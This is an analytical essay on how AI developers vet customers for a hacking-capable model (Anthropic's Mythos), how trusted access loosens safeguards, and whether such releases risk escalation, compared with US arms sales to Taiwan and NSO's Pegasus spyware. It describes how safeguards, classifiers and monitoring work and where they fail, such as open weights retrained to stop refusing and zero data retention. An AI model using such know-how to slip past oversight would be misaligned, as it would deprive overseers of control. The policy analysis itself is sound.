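# How AI developers decide which customers may use dangerous capabilities, and whether such releases risk escalation

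## What selective release is and what could escalate

Selective release means giving a capability to chosen customers while withholding it from the public. Governments have long handled weapons and spying tools this way. In 2026 the developers of the most advanced AI systems do it too, mainly for hacking and biology, where the same skill can protect people or harm them. They usually do it through a trusted access program, in which a developer vets customers and loosens a model's safeguards for those it approves. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests: training to refuse, automatic classifiers and monitoring.

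Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in software and writes exploits, which are code that uses those flaws, for instance to break in. Three customers ask for it. A bank wants to search its own systems before criminals do. A penetration-testing firm wants it for red teaming, which is authorised attack on a client's systems to find their weaknesses. The foreign ministry of another country says it has embassy networks to protect. The developer can refuse all three, serve all three, or serve some of them on conditions.

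Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received similar requests in April 2026, when it was sharing a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only with selected organisations. CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* describes banks on several continents seeking access. PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the US Treasury also wanted to use the model to look for vulnerabilities.

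### Why one model serves both attack and repair

The main goal of this kind of work is to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Anthropic reported that it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of them within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company saw reason for hope because the abilities that make such a model dangerous also make it good at finding and fixing flaws.

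Defensive and offensive uses are hard to separate because they begin with the same work. The model reads a program's code, looks for places where the program mishandles its input, and tests each suspected flaw by building an exploit. A defender needs that test about as much as an attacker does, because many suspected flaws are false alarms and a working exploit shows which are real. The work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker breaks in. Until then, the bank, the testing firm and a criminal could all send the model the same request, so the developer can learn little from its wording. This is the main reason developers look at the customer as well as the prompt.

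Repair also takes longer than discovery, because somebody has to write the patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. When Anthropic's security blog described the flaws the model had found, over 99% were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details. A capability that helps attackers and defenders equally to find flaws can therefore favour attackers until the patches are installed.

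### Hosted access and released weights

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Under hosted access, that file stays on servers the developer controls. The customer sends a prompt, and the servers run the model and return the output. Because every request passes through its servers, the developer can cap how much each account uses the model and monitor that use. hugobowne's *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes automatic classifiers that monitor for misuse, in addition to the limit on who gets access.

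The developer can also withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals of two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure that it complied, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. New York time, and the shutdown came the same day. Withdrawal can evidently be fast, but this one also cut off American customers, whom the order did not name.

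An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can then copy the file, run it on a computer with no link to the developer, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer has no prompts to inspect and no account to close. If a developer approves the wrong customer for a hosted model, it can end that customer's future access the next day, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In an intermediate case, a developer gives the weights to one chosen customer, such as a ministry that insists on using its own machines. That looks more like an arms sale, where the supplier relies after delivery on a contract and the buyer's good faith.

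Hosting also has limits. Customers keep any exploits the model has already written for them after their accounts close. Some customers obtain zero data retention, which means the developer stores none of their prompts or outputs and has little to examine later. Limiting access to a closed list also does not guarantee that only the people on it get in. US officials were reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

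### Four choices in every release

The developer's answer to its three applicants contains four separate choices: which capability, which customer, what proof, and in what form.

Explaining a known software flaw, finding a new one, writing a working exploit and running a whole attack are different tasks, and a developer can permit some of them and block the rest.

Choosing which customers get a capability also affects those left out. Some banks without Mythos Preview were asking in April 2026 whether JPMorgan Chase, which had it, had received an advantage, a source told Reuters in a report carried by CNA. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out a strategy called differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers.

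AI developers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify who a customer is and what the customer will do, both before service begins and while it runs. The term comes from banking, where it refers to the identity checks a bank makes before opening an account. Banks then monitor the account for signs of crime such as money laundering. Of the three applicants, the bank can show that it owns the systems it wants to search. The testing firm can show a contract with its client, but it has a new contract every few weeks. The ministry can prove its identity beyond doubt, but its purpose may still be unclear.

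Finally, the developer chooses what form of access to give. It can hand over the raw model, with few safeguards or none. It can offer the ordinary model with reduced refusals, meaning safeguards loosened so that the model does sensitive work for an approved user. Or it can sell a finished product that shows only results. The customer submits its code and gets back a list of flaws with proposed patches, but never instructs the model directly. The finished product would probably be enough for the bank, but the testing firm needs more access because its clients pay to see a break-in that works.

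Developers often group these choices into access tiers. Each tier allows a set of tasks and requires a set of checks, and customers who want to do more must pass more demanding checks.

### Three senses of escalation

Escalation here means that a rival responds to a release by taking a more dangerous course of action. The rival may be a state, a competing developer or an attacker.

Escalation between states could begin if the foreign ministry got the model. A neighbouring government, unable to tell whether the ministry was patching its embassies' systems or looking for a way into someone else's, might assume the worse and expand its own hacking. Public evidence from 2026 shows the fear more clearly than the response. *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), an LB.ua article relaying a Reuters report, says the Trump administration aggressively supervised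 releases by Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI out of concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use such systems. This shows a government restricting its own companies, but it does not document a rival changing course.

Selective release could start a race between developers. If one company opens a hacking model to a few hundred customers, a competitor that fears losing them might release its own model sooner, to more people, or with weaker safeguards. The chief executive of Morgan Stanley, which had access to Mythos Preview, told analysts that "other competitive products" would follow. But governments can also slow releases. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners (relayed by LB.ua).

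Between attackers and defenders, the danger is that attackers may strike sooner. An exploit for a zero-day is useful only until the software's owner fixes the flaw. If criminals learn that banks now have a tool that finds such flaws quickly, they have a reason to use the exploits they hold before the flaws are fixed. This argument rests on incentives and would be hard to confirm, because attackers seldom explain their timing. In July 2026 Canada's federal banking regulator raised a related concern, warning the country's largest institutions that advanced AI could leave them less time to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

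### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

A supplier might accept some risk of escalation if the release also discouraged attacks. Strategists distinguish two ways of doing that. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with a penalty afterwards, which need not be related to the place or method of the attack. A state uses it when it promises to hack back or impose sanctions. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it "infeasible or unlikely to succeed", a phrase cited in *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) by the Australian navy's Sea Power Centre. Banks do this when they patch their systems.

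Threatening to punish cyberattacks works only if the victim can identify the attacker. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) argues that denial, which means making attacks harder to carry out, avoids this problem because it also works against unidentified attackers. Nye also thinks the usual analogy with nuclear weapons is misleading, because nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack and no state expects that of its cyber defences. Crime is a closer comparison, since states keep trying to deter it even though they can't prevent all of it.

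A serious objection is that an attacker often loses little when a hacking attempt fails, and can try again tomorrow or try somebody else. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by other scholars, including the proposition that successful defence does not discourage attackers. If that is right, giving the bank a flaw-finding model reduces what attackers get without much reducing how often they try. That would still be useful, but more as protection than as deterrence.

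The distinction also matters for the choice of customer. The bank would use the model mostly for denial. The foreign ministry could use it to patch its own networks or to prepare retaliation against someone else's, and its neighbours would have trouble telling which.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this difficulty, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). One side's steps to protect itself can make another side less secure, even when neither wants a fight. Within a country, Jervis notes, a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening law-abiding neighbours. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Good intentions did not remove the threat, and no government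 can bind its successors to its intentions.

The dilemma depends on there being no authority above the parties, so it applies to the three kinds of rivalry to different degrees. It applies fully between states. It is weaker between two developers in the same country, because their government can restrain both, as OpenAI's postponement suggests. It hardly applies between a bank and a criminal, because making criminals feel less secure is not a concern, but there is still a practical risk that they will attack sooner.

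Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which he divides into a question of cost (does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of offence?) and a question of timing (is it better to strike first or to absorb the blow?). If defence is cheaper, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. If striking first gives an advantage, even a peaceful state has reason to attack in a crisis.

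The other variable is whether states can distinguish offensive from defensive equipment. If the equipment that protects a state is useless for attack, the state can arm itself without frightening others, and a state that buys offensive equipment reveals that it plans to attack. Combining the two variables produces four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
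| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel secure |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; buying offensive arms gives warning | Doubly stable |

Specialists disagree about where hacking belongs in this table. Many think offence has the advantage online, but Lohn finds no consensus and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one success and chooses the target and the moment, but the defender designs the network the attacker must cross and can monitor it. Lohn wrote a year before Mythos Preview, so his conclusion rests on arguments about future models, not experience with this one.

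Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence may matter as much as the balance itself. Jervis argues that the technology of 1914 favoured defence, but that Europe's leaders mobilised in a hurry because they believed it favoured offence. A developer that announces a large gain in its model's hacking ability could likewise change rival governments' beliefs about that balance, whatever the model can do in practice.

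It looks hard to tell whether a raw model is offensive or defensive. Lohn also examines the proposition that offence and defence in cyberspace are similar and inform one another. It is one of a set that Jervis collected with two colleagues late in his life. Jervis had earlier answered a more general form of this objection. Diplomats between the world wars complained that every weapon is offensive or defensive depending on where one stands. He replied that some weapons clearly belong to one category even if others are hard to classify, and he offered some tests. Fortifications are defensive because they cannot move into enemy territory. Weapons that rely on surprise are almost always offensive.

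By those tests, a zero-day exploit is offensive, since it works only while the victim is unaware of the flaw, and a patch is defensive, like a fort. A model that produces both falls in between. The choice of form therefore matters for more than convenience. If the foreign ministry receives a product that returns patches for its own code, neighbouring states have less to fear than if it receives a model that writes exploits on request, provided they can find out which it received.

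Even then they may not relax completely. Jervis points out that criminals wear bulletproof vests too, and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Similarly, a state with well-patched networks has less to fear from retaliation if it decides to attack. Quantity matters too. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States would allow Japan only 60% as many heavy cruisers as it had itself, not the 70% Japan wanted, and the Japanese spokesman took the refusal as a sign that the Americans meant to keep open the possibility of attack. To avoid that inference, a supplier has to limit how much it provides as well as what kind. This is the idea behind the sufficiency principle, which calls for supplying enough to deter an attack but not enough to threaten a rival.

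## Why the United States limits the arms it sells Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.4 million people, which China claims as its territory but has never controlled. The United States is the island's main arms supplier, but it also wants to avoid a war with China. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Taiwan* (2025) describes the difficulty as helping Taiwan defend itself without setting off that war.

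The sufficiency principle is one answer to that difficulty. It sets a minimum and a maximum for what a supplier provides, in both kind and quantity. Let D be the least that would deter an attack, and T the least that would give the rival reason to feel threatened. The supplier should provide at least D but less than T, which is possible only if D is smaller than T. If D is equal to or larger than T, the supplier faces the worst form of the security dilemma, in which anything strong enough to deter an attack also gives the rival reason to feel threatened.

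### The law and the communiqué

In 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which still governs the arms sales. According to the official text on the US government's govinfo site, the Act made it American policy to provide Taiwan with "arms of a defensive character". It also committed the United States to supply as many as Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability".

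The President and Congress must decide what is sufficient "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan", after American military authorities have reviewed those needs. Taiwan can ask for a weapon but cannot decide whether it gets one, and Beijing has no formal say. *Taiwan Relations Act in a New Era of Security Cooperation* (2025), an analysis from FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, argues that the Act's brevity leaves each administration plenty of discretion.

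The United States agreed to limit its arms sales to Taiwan in a joint communiqué with China on 17 August 1982. It stated that it did not seek "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan" and that its sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, according to the copy of the *Joint Communique* (1982) kept by the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy in Taipei.

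The Act and the communiqué conflict. The Act bases sales only on Taiwan's needs, so Beijing's fear of a weapon gives a president no legal ground for withholding it. The communiqué limits sales according to past sales, regardless of what Taiwan may come to need. President Ronald Reagan dealt with this conflict in an internal memo on the day of the communiqué, writing that any reduction in sales depended on peace (Reagan, 1982, *1982 Reagan Memo DECLASSIFIED*). He also gave Taiwan six assurances, including that Washington had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales or to consult Beijing about them.

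A ceiling fixed at past levels was bound to become harder to keep to as China's forces grew. By March 2009 the Pentagon was telling Congress that Taiwan's air force no longer dominated the skies over the strait. Taiwan needed more arms than before to deter an attack. It could probably also hold more without threatening China, since a stronger China has less to fear from any given number of jets, but the communiqué did not allow for either change.

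### One request for fighters, 2006 to 2026

Taiwan formally asked for new F-16C/D fighters in 2006. Fighters are hard to classify as defensive arms because the same aircraft can intercept bombers over Taipei or bomb an airfield on the mainland. Neither George W. Bush nor Barack Obama accepted the request.

The military case for new aircraft was fairly strong. In February 2010 the Pentagon reported that Taiwan had almost 400 combat aircraft but that far fewer could operate. The old F-5s had reached the end of their service life, the home-built fighters could not keep up repeated missions, and the French Mirages needed frequent, expensive maintenance. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, a history of the major sales published in January 2015, observed that two administrations had held back for almost four years before this assessment existed, and raised the question of what basis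 they had.

On 21 September 2011 Obama notified Congress of three programmes worth $5.9 billion, including an upgrade of the F-16A/B fighters that Taiwan already owned. The upgrade could fit the sufficiency principle, since it improved Taiwan's air defence without adding aircraft for Beijing to worry about. But that principle probably wasn't why the United States withheld new jets, because the Pentagon's findings were a reason to sell them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (November 2026) counts 2011–2015 as one of four major disruptions in the sales since 2005. It attributes many of the delays to American concern that support for Taiwan would damage cooperation with Beijing.

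Washington has been unwilling to sell Taiwan its most advanced fighters, such as the stealthy F-22 and F-35, according to Defense News' *Taiwan’s first two F-16V fighter jets arrive to bolster defenses against China* (2026). In 2019, however, the first Trump administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16Vs, the most advanced version of the F-16 in production, for $8 billion. The sale was meant to strengthen Taiwan's air combat capabilities, according to Indian Defense News' *Taiwan Receives First F-16V Fighters As Air Force Strengthens* (2026). Taiwan finished upgrading its older F-16s to the same standard in 2023. The first two new aircraft landed on 2 October 2026, twenty years after the original request, and the full order will take the fleet above 200.

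Beijing has opposed the sales throughout, arguing that they undermine its claim to sovereignty over the island. That objection applies equally to upgrade kits and new aircraft.

The dispute over fighters also shows that how much is "enough to deter" depends on the kind of attack. Successive American administrations have urged Taiwan to adopt a "porcupine" strategy of anti-ship missiles, sea mines and other small, cheap weapons that would slow an invasion and inflict heavy losses. Some in Taiwan's defence establishment answer that the island also faces pressure short of invasion. Chinese aircraft fly near it almost daily, and Taiwan sends up fighters to shadow them, a job that missiles and mines cannot do. A force strong enough to deter a landing may therefore be unable to handle harassment, and the weapons suited to that task look less purely defensive.

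### The packages of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the second Trump administration approved the largest arms sale to Taiwan ever, worth about $11 billion, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*. The package included 82 HIMARS rocket launchers, 420 army tactical missiles, 60 howitzers, attack drones and anti-tank missiles. All the agreements signed from 2008 to 2011 came to $6.5 billion, though prices have risen since and not every approved sale goes through.

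China's foreign ministry demanded an immediate stop to the arms sales and threatened "resolute and forceful measures", according to TRT World's *US approves $11B in weapons sales to Taiwan*. Beijing then sanctioned more than 20 American defence contractors and ten executives and held major exercises around Taiwan before the end of the year, according to Mawyer (2026), *Xi Warns of Conflict as Trump Expands Taiwan Arms Pipeline*. Mawyer's piece is a personal newsletter, so it is a weaker source than the news reports.

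A second package, worth about $14 billion, has stalled. Congress cleared it informally in January 2026, but the White House has not sent the required formal notification. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Trump said he was holding the package back and called it a "very good negotiating chip". Xi had warned at that summit that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. The administration says it is delaying the sale because American forces need the munitions for the war with Iran. The package was still on hold after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and one American analyst expected no announcement for at least another month, according to *Expert*, a Bulgarian news report from Fakti.bg.

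The stalled package consists largely of air defence: Patriot interceptors, other anti-aircraft missiles, a radar and a command system. These are about as defensive as weapons get, and more so than the rockets and missiles approved in December 2025. If the sufficiency principle alone governed the sales, one would expect the interceptors to be approved more easily.

### What the principle relies on

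The principle works only if five conditions hold. The sales to Taiwan meet some of them much better than others.

**Only some arms are clearly defensive.** Sea mines and interceptors are, but fighters and long-range missiles are harder to classify. A 2024 law that authorises security assistance for Taiwan's self-defence lists "long-range precision fires" alongside radars and mine-clearing equipment. Taiwan could use such missiles defensively, to sink an invasion fleet as it gathers, but because the strait is only about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, it could also use them to strike mainland bases first.

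**Quantities can be limited.** This is the easiest condition for conventional arms to meet. If Taiwan buys 66 aircraft, it cannot copy them to make more. Missiles run out once a war starts, and aircraft need a supply of parts, which made up all of a $330 million sale in November 2025. A supplier can therefore limit the quantity at the start and tighten the limit later.

**Beijing can see which arms Taiwan receives.** Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival can observe it. The executive branch must notify Congress of major sales, and these notifications become public. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, lists individual items with their prices, such as $375 million for Javelin anti-tank missiles. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) recorded that the first F-16s had arrived and that there were no new notifications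 that month. Beijing can presumably track sales at least as closely. It can see less of the training and planning that the U.S. and Taiwanese militaries have quietly expanded since the late 1990s.

**The recipient cannot easily pass the capability on.** Weapons are bulky and traceable, and the supplier can attach conditions to them. The 2024 law allows the Pentagon to pay for modifications that protect the technology and for end-use monitoring, which checks what the recipient does with equipment after delivery. Such conditions can also bind third countries. LBCI's *US defense chief has yet to approve Patriot missiles* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that some of the Patriot interceptors Washington had allocated to Ukraine were in European arsenals in November 2026, awaiting American approval for transfer. The supplier has less control over what a weapon produces. O'Connor (2025), in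 *Weekly Taiwan Arms Tracker*, noted that Taiwan's air force told legislators the American restrictions on its new MQ-9B drones do not cover the data they collect.

**The supplier is a government.** Unlike a private company, it can negotiate with a rival state and promise restraint in return for something, as Reagan did when he tied the limit on sales to peace. It can also make up for a modest supply of weapons with its own forces. The Taiwan Relations Act does not oblige the United States to fight for Taiwan, but it makes it American policy to keep the capacity to do so. Taiwan can therefore deter an attack with fewer arms than it would need alone, which makes it easier for the United States to limit its sales.

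A state can still send confusing signals. Analysts at the German Marshall Fund argue that China sees the current hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of sales, although Reagan's assurances were supposed to rule out even consulting China.

### Whether Beijing reacts to the weapon or to the sale

Much of Beijing's behaviour suggests that it cares less about what a weapon can do than about the sale's implication that Taiwan is not part of China. The parts sale of November 2025 was about a thirtieth of the size of the December package but, by Mawyer's account, drew similar outrage. China also stepped up its military operations near the island after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, although the visit involved no weapons. It has kept operations at the new level, and its aircraft now often cross the informal line down the middle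 of the strait, which they rarely did before 2022.

If this is right, the sufficiency principle has a serious problem, because T, the level at which the rival feels threatened, would be close to zero and any sale would exceed it. Choosing mines over missiles, or 66 jets over 100, would then not make Beijing more restrained and might leave Taiwan weaker.

Defenders of the sales can reply that the principle is not meant to prevent protest. Taiwan's envoy in Washington, Alexander Yui, argued in September 2026 that the arms serve to prevent a conflict, not provoke one, according to IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026). China has objected to American sales for decades without invading. In October 2026 people familiar with US thinking told Reuters that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. The arms may have helped deter an invasion,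 but this evidence hardly proves it, since crossing the strait to invade would be difficult and dangerous for China in any case.

Washington has never sold Taiwan the weapons that would threaten China most, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to them. Beijing has protested similarly over very different sales, which may mean that the type of weapon doesn't affect its response, or only that no sale so far has been threatening enough to change Chinese military plans. Stealth aircraft might provoke a different response because they rely on surprise, which Jervis considered a mark of offensive weapons. In a crisis, they could give China a reason to strike before Taiwan used them.

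I think the reply succeeds for invasion and fails for harassment.

Limits on the weapons plausibly affect what Chinese planners fear in a war, but China seems to base its patrols, exercises and sanctions on the politics of a sale, and choosing a more defensive weapon does little to avert them. The timing of sales may matter more to Beijing's reaction. The German Marshall Fund's analysts expect Beijing's anger to grow the longer the present hold lasts, and recommend resuming sales with a small tranche. Bush and Obama instead saved up several programmes and notified Congress of them on a single day. Smaller, more regular sales might each matter less politically, although the reported outrage over $330 million of aircraft parts suggests the gain would be modest.

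## How Pegasus was sold to vetted governments

Pegasus, a program for spying on phones, comes from a private company, Israel's NSO Group, whereas the supplier in the Taiwan sales is a government. It is the closest precedent for a firm selling a hacking capability to chosen customers. NSO, founded in 2010, sells it only to state intelligence agencies, police forces and militaries. The company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* reported 60 customers in 40 countries, and the 2023 edition reported 56 in 31.

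Pegasus copies data from the phone itself, so it bypasses end-to-end encryption, which protects messages only in transit. Some attacks work without the owner clicking on anything, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. Customers buy a licence that caps how many phones they may infect in a given period. For every sale, the customer must pass NSO's own review and Israel's defence ministry must grant an export licence.

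### NSO's review of its customers

NSO adopted its review procedure in April 2020. Its compliance staff first give the customer's country a score from 1 to 100, based on published indices of press freedom, corruption, the rule of law and similar matters. They then put the proposed sale in a category from A (least risky) to D, depending on the product, the type of agency, the length of the licence and the area where the agency could use it. In the 2023 version of the procedure, the score and category combined as follows.

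| Country score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 60** | Low risk | Low risk | Moderate risk | No sale |
| **46–60** | Low risk | Moderate risk | Elevated risk | No sale |
| **26–45** | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | Elevated risk | No sale |
| **Below 25** | No sale | No sale | No sale | No sale |

NSO raised the minimum score from 20 to 25 in 2021, and it kept a list of 58 countries it would not do business with. Riskier sales required more research, such as reports from outside investigators. A board committee could veto any sale with elevated risk. Two of its five members in 2023, the chief executive and the general counsel, also sat on the three-person management committee that first decided whether to pursue the sale.

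From May 2020 to April 2021, NSO rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus sales on human rights grounds. For 2021 to 2023, it reported rejecting about 10% of new opportunities and valued the rejected business at more than $80 million a year, roughly 35% of the value under consideration. If the 10% and 35% figures cover the same sales, the rejected deals were much larger than average, which gave NSO a stronger financial incentive to approve them.

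The company also cut off existing customers. Between 2016 and its 2021 report, it disconnected five after investigating misuse and ended its dealings with five more over human rights concerns, at a cost of over $100 million. In 2022 and 2023 it suspended or terminated another six and lost $57 million in revenue.

All these figures come from NSO itself, and it has since published fewer of them. Its report for 2024 listed three investigations and one customer cut off. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) pointed out in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* that the next report, in January 2026, gave no such numbers. NSO was trying to enter the American market at the time.

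Customers promise in their contracts to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, to obtain any warrant the law requires, and not to target people for their political opinions. NSO says it cannot see in real time whom customers target. Pegasus keeps a log that customers cannot alter, but NSO may inspect it only with the customer's permission. A customer that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can lose access, and NSO can shut down the whole system remotely.

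### The export licence

Israel treats Pegasus as a defence article. NSO needs one licence from the defence ministry's Defence Export Controls Agency to market it to a foreign government and another to export it. The foreign government must also sign a declaration to the ministry about how it will use the tool. NSO reported in 2021 that the agency had turned down its applications "in quite a few cases", but did not name the countries.

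Israel's export licence can also restrict where or against whom an approved government can use Pegasus. NSO configures each customer's system to match the limits in the licence and the contract, and the customer cannot change those settings.

### Ukraine and Estonia

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, three newspapers reported that Israel had made licensing decisions to avoid angering Moscow. The newspapers relied on unnamed people familiar with the decisions, and their accounts differ in places.

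Ukraine wanted Pegasus to hack Russian phones. Israel's defence ministry refused to license the sale, The New York Times reported in *Israel Blocked Sale of Pegasus Spyware to Ukraine and Estonia* (2022). The newspaper traced Ukraine's attempts to buy it to the period after Russia took Crimea in 2014, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel blocked sale of Pegasus spyware to Ukraine, Estonia*. Sources in a joint investigation by The Guardian and The Washington Post described requests since 2019, according to The New Arab's *Israel barred Pegasus spyware sale to Ukraine fearing Russian wrath*.

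The Post's sources said the export agency had refused NSO a licence even to offer Pegasus to Ukraine, though it was unclear when. Israeli officials did not want to provoke Russian forces, which were at the time helping Syria fight a rebellion near Israel's north-eastern border, according to The Hill's *Israel blocked Ukrainian effort to get spyware over fears of upsetting Russia*. The Guardian's sources said the officials worried that Russia would see the monitoring of its phone numbers as an act of aggression. According to Gizmodo's summary, the United States reportedly wanted Ukraine to have the tool.

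Estonia, which opened negotiations in 2018, got further. Israel at first approved the sale, apparently unaware that Estonia meant to use Pegasus on Russian phones. Estonia made a large down payment on the $30 million price, according to eesti.ca, a news site for Estonians abroad. About a year after the talks began, a senior Russian defence official contacted Israel, and Israel's defence ministry then barred Estonia from using Pegasus on any Russian mobile number anywhere in the world, Middle East Eye reported. According to eesti.ca, the official complained that Estonia had already used the spyware on his phone, but other accounts describe the complaint differently.

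When asked about the reports, the Israeli ministry said that its export decisions took "security and strategic considerations" into account, but it did not confirm that Russia was the reason.

If the accounts are right, Israel restricted two governments' access to Pegasus to avoid provoking a third. Ukraine did not receive it, and Estonia could not use it against the targets it had bought it for, though it could use it against others. An arms supplier could hardly impose such a limit on a fighter jet, which can fly in any direction.

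The sufficiency principle would also have required Israel to ask what Ukraine needed to deter an attack. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that it did, and the principle would have been hard to apply to Pegasus anyway. Intelligence from Russian phones might have warned Ukraine of an attack, but spyware relies on surprise, which makes it offensive by Jervis's test. Israel was mainly protecting its relations with Moscow, to Ukraine's detriment.

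It is unknown whether the restraint prevented anything. Russia approached Israel about Estonia, which is better evidence of a rival's objection than most cases provide. But the accounts do not show what Russia would have done if Israel had ignored the objection.

### What investigators found

Neither gate stopped governments that spied on journalists and critics from getting Pegasus. In July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO published its first transparency report, a group of news organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project. More than 80 journalists had worked for months on a leak of over 50,000 records of phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected for surveillance, according to *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* by Forbidden Stories, the non-profit that coordinated the work. The clients were in at least ten countries.

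A number's presence in the leak did not prove that Pegasus had infected the phone, which somebody had to examine to find out. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and found traces of a hack from a few days after his death. NSO replied that customers had not used its technology to monitor Khashoggi or the relatives named in the journalists' questions.

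Forbidden Stories said it had documented misuse in Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan, Morocco, India, Mexico and Hungary, among other places. NSO had sought to reassure people by saying that most of its customers were in the EU or the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but Hungary belongs to both and Mexico to the OECD. Misuse in these two countries is a problem for NSO's scoring method, because a country's average standing in published indices is evidently a poor guide to what one of its intelligence agencies will do.

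Gizmodo reported that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had identified at least 45 countries where Pegasus had been deployed, and that many of those countries had used it against journalists, activists, dissidents and children. NSO contested some of the group's work. Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker* lists letters the two exchanged between February and May 2021 over a report called *The Great iPwn*.

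NSO's general defence was that misuse was rare. It said in 2021 that allegations over three years amounted to less than 0.5% of the occasions on which customers used Pegasus. But that figure includes only misuse that somebody noticed, and spyware is hidden from its victims. NSO relied largely on outsiders to discover what its customers were doing. Of the 12 investigations and preliminary reviews it carried out in 2020, 11 began with outside whistleblowers, the press or campaign groups.

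Even when a victim came forward, NSO's answers could be inconclusive. When Human Rights Watch (2022) asked about the targeting of its employee Fakih, NSO said it had seen no evidence of targeting by an existing customer. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a former customer might have been responsible, or that NSO might have had incomplete information because its investigations depend on the client's cooperation.

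It is also uncertain how much NSO could see. Court papers released in 2024 stated that NSO, not its customers, "installs and extracts" the data, as Kirchgaessner reported in *NSO – not government clients – operates its spyware* (2024), but NSO insists in its transparency reports that it does not operate Pegasus. If the court papers are right, the company had a much better chance to prevent misuse than it admitted.

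Some of the misuse predates NSO's April 2020 vetting procedure, so it is mainly evidence against the looser vetting that came before. But NSO cut off six customers in 2022 and 2023, about one for every nine it still had, and attributed the terminations to possible systematic misuse. By then, it was supposed to review each customer again every year.

### Sanctions and lawsuits

In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which barred American firms from supplying the company with technology or services. US officials said they needed to counter a largely ungoverned market in spyware that foreign governments had used to track critics. The listing hurt NSO's reputation and supplies, but the company still reported 56 customers two years later. NSO has tried to get off the list, so far without success. In November 2025 it announced that David Friedman, a former US ambassador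 to Israel and an associate of Donald Trump, would become its chairman (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*).

The most consequential lawsuit came from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, which accused NSO of using its network in 2019 to attack about 1,400 accounts. Their owners included journalists, human rights advocates and officials in 20 countries. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that sum excessive in October 2025 and cut it to about $4 million (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). She also issued a permanent injunction against targeting WhatsApp and its users, which NSO had warned could put it out of business. NSO's appeal against the injunction was still pending in June 2026 (Singh, *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm*, 2026).

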